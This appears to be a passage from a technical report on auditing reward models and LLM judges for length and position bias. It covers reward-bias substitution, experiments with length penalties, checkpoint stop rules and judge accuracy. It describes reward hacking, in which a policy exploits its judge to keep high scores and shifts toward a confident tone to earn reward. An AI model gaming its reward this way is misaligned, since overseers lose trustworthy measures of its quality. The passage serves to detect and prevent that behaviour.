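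An audit measures a reward on a fixed set of answers, but training changes which answers the policy writes. Features also tend to occur together. Long answers, for example, often contain more hedging, so a length penalty can also make answers sound more confident. If the reward model favours a confident tone, training can then raise the reward through tone.

The paper proves the point with a simple model. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and only quality has real value. A correction removes the length term completely. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, and $\sigma$ the correlation between length and quality. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, the correction changes the trained policy's averages by

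$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\sigma}{\beta}.$$

The minus signs appear because the old reward for length also encouraged whatever was correlated with length. If longer answers were better, removing that reward lowers quality. The table shows four starting policies with $\beta = 1$ and illustrative correlations.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
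|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same audit sample, reward model and correction, so they get the same audit scores. This would be true even if the auditors knew the real quality of every answer in the sample. Only the starting policy differs, and the audit doesn't examine it.

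The proof holds only if the audit sample differs from the starting policy's own answers. The gate requires a sample from the data to be labelled, which in the running example comes from the model in training, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. In principle, the team could predict the trained policy's averages by weighting each audited answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward.

This works only if training changes the policy very little. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, weighting $n$ answers leaves an effective number of about $n e^{-(s/\beta)^2}$. For 400 answers to one prompt, this is 147 when $s$ equals $\beta$ but only 7 when $s$ is twice $\beta$, so a few unusual answers then determine the estimate.

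### Evidence that this happens

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four copies at each setting.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
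| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The largest length penalty shortened answers as intended and didn't reduce multiple-choice accuracy. But the model answered far fewer open-ended questions correctly, and its stated confidence rose slightly. Neither change occurred in training without a penalty, so the penalty caused them. A team that tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

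The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers didn't test whether the policy relied more on a confident tone to earn its reward. They also chose the size of the penalty without measuring the length bias it was meant to correct. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and the largest penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the damage may be mostly due to overcorrection. The smaller penalty brought length close to its original level, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to clearly distinguish from chance with four copies.

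A second experiment tested published corrections for length bias. A small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each selected one, with and without a correction. The calibration method of Huang and colleagues reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all prompts. But the selection is made among answers to the same prompt, and there the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On mathematics problems, the calibration lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%, while accuracy for the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

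Fein and colleagues' own correction did better than the calibration method on most measures. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and they ran the calibration method with default settings, so the comparison isn't independent. Whichever method is better, before a scalar reward model is used in training it should pass a length test that compares responses to the same prompt, because a correlation pooled across prompts can improve while the model's choices get worse.

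The paper also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. The corrections may still have worked. In 12 cases, the researchers measured an improvement in the trained policy but didn't check enough of its other features.

### Repeating the audit during training

The first audit is still useful despite this objection. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself cites an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers the models selected, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained with PPO. An audit can therefore screen out bad signals, but a pass has to be provisional, especially after a correction.

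The paper recommends testing a correction by looking at the answers a policy gives once the correction is applied. Before the full run, the team can train two small copies of the policy for a few hundred steps, one with the corrected signal and one with the original, or use each signal to pick the best of many answers. The team then compares the results on length, stated confidence, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) and accuracy. It should repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, because the outcome depends on the starting model.

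The team needs a tolerance for each feature, since no two training runs give identical results. The paper suggests using the margin of error. With five independent features and a 95% interval for each, however, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when none has. A team that tracks many features should use wider margins or confirm a change with new answers before acting on it.

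During the full run, the team repeats the swap test and the length-exchange test at regular checkpoints, using new answers from the current policy. The results can change even if the judge doesn't. As training makes the policy's answers more alike, the quality gaps between them shrink and their order decides more verdicts. In the running example, the judge's flip rate could start at 20% and exceed 30% later in training, and the team would then lose more pairs to ties than it had planned for.

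The team also has to decide in advance when to stop. In the running example, it could pause training if any of these things happened:

- a bias measure exceeded its limit at two checkpoints in a row;
- accuracy on open questions fell below the starting model's by more than the margin of error;
- average length, confidence or sycophancy moved outside its tolerance without a gain in accuracy.

After a pause, the team would return to the last checkpoint that met all the conditions and correct or replace the signal before continuing. Requiring two failures in a row prevents many false alarms but allows some extra training on a bad signal. Accuracy must be measured using a source other than the judge that supplies the labels, because a policy that has learned to exploit that judge will keep getting high scores from it.

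These checks cover only the features the team measures. Lamparth and colleagues recommend wording even a successful result as "no substitution within the measured panel". The team should also read a sample of the policy's answers at each checkpoint, since a new pattern in the answers may not match any measured feature.

### Accuracy needs its own test

A signal that passes both bias tests makes few errors due to position or length, but it can still be wrong for other reasons. A judge that always picked the less accurate answer, regardless of position or length, would pass both tests.

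The gate therefore needs a minimum accuracy, and the lower end of the confidence interval must meet it. Suppose the team tests the judge on 300 pairs with known correct answers and requires it to be right in both orders on at least 65% of them. It is right in both orders on 225 pairs (75%), wrong in both on 15, and changes its choice when the order is swapped on the other 60. The 95% confidence interval is 70% to 80%, so the judge passes. If the team marks the 60 inconsistent pairs as ties, 225 of the remaining 240 labels (94%) are correct.

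Accuracy on a different task is a poor substitute for this test. When *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges by agreement with reference labels, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

The paper recommends reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If two answers are equally likely to be correct, a judge that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.6. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is useful when one label is much more common than the others, because a judge can then score well by always choosing that label.

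The paper's figures probably exaggerate the difference between agreement and kappa. GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.2% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.45. The paper assumes chance agreement of about one third, so 83.2% agreement should give a kappa of 0.75. The reported kappa is lower probably because it includes pairs that people called ties, while the agreement figure leaves them out. A team that reports both figures should calculate them from the same pairs.
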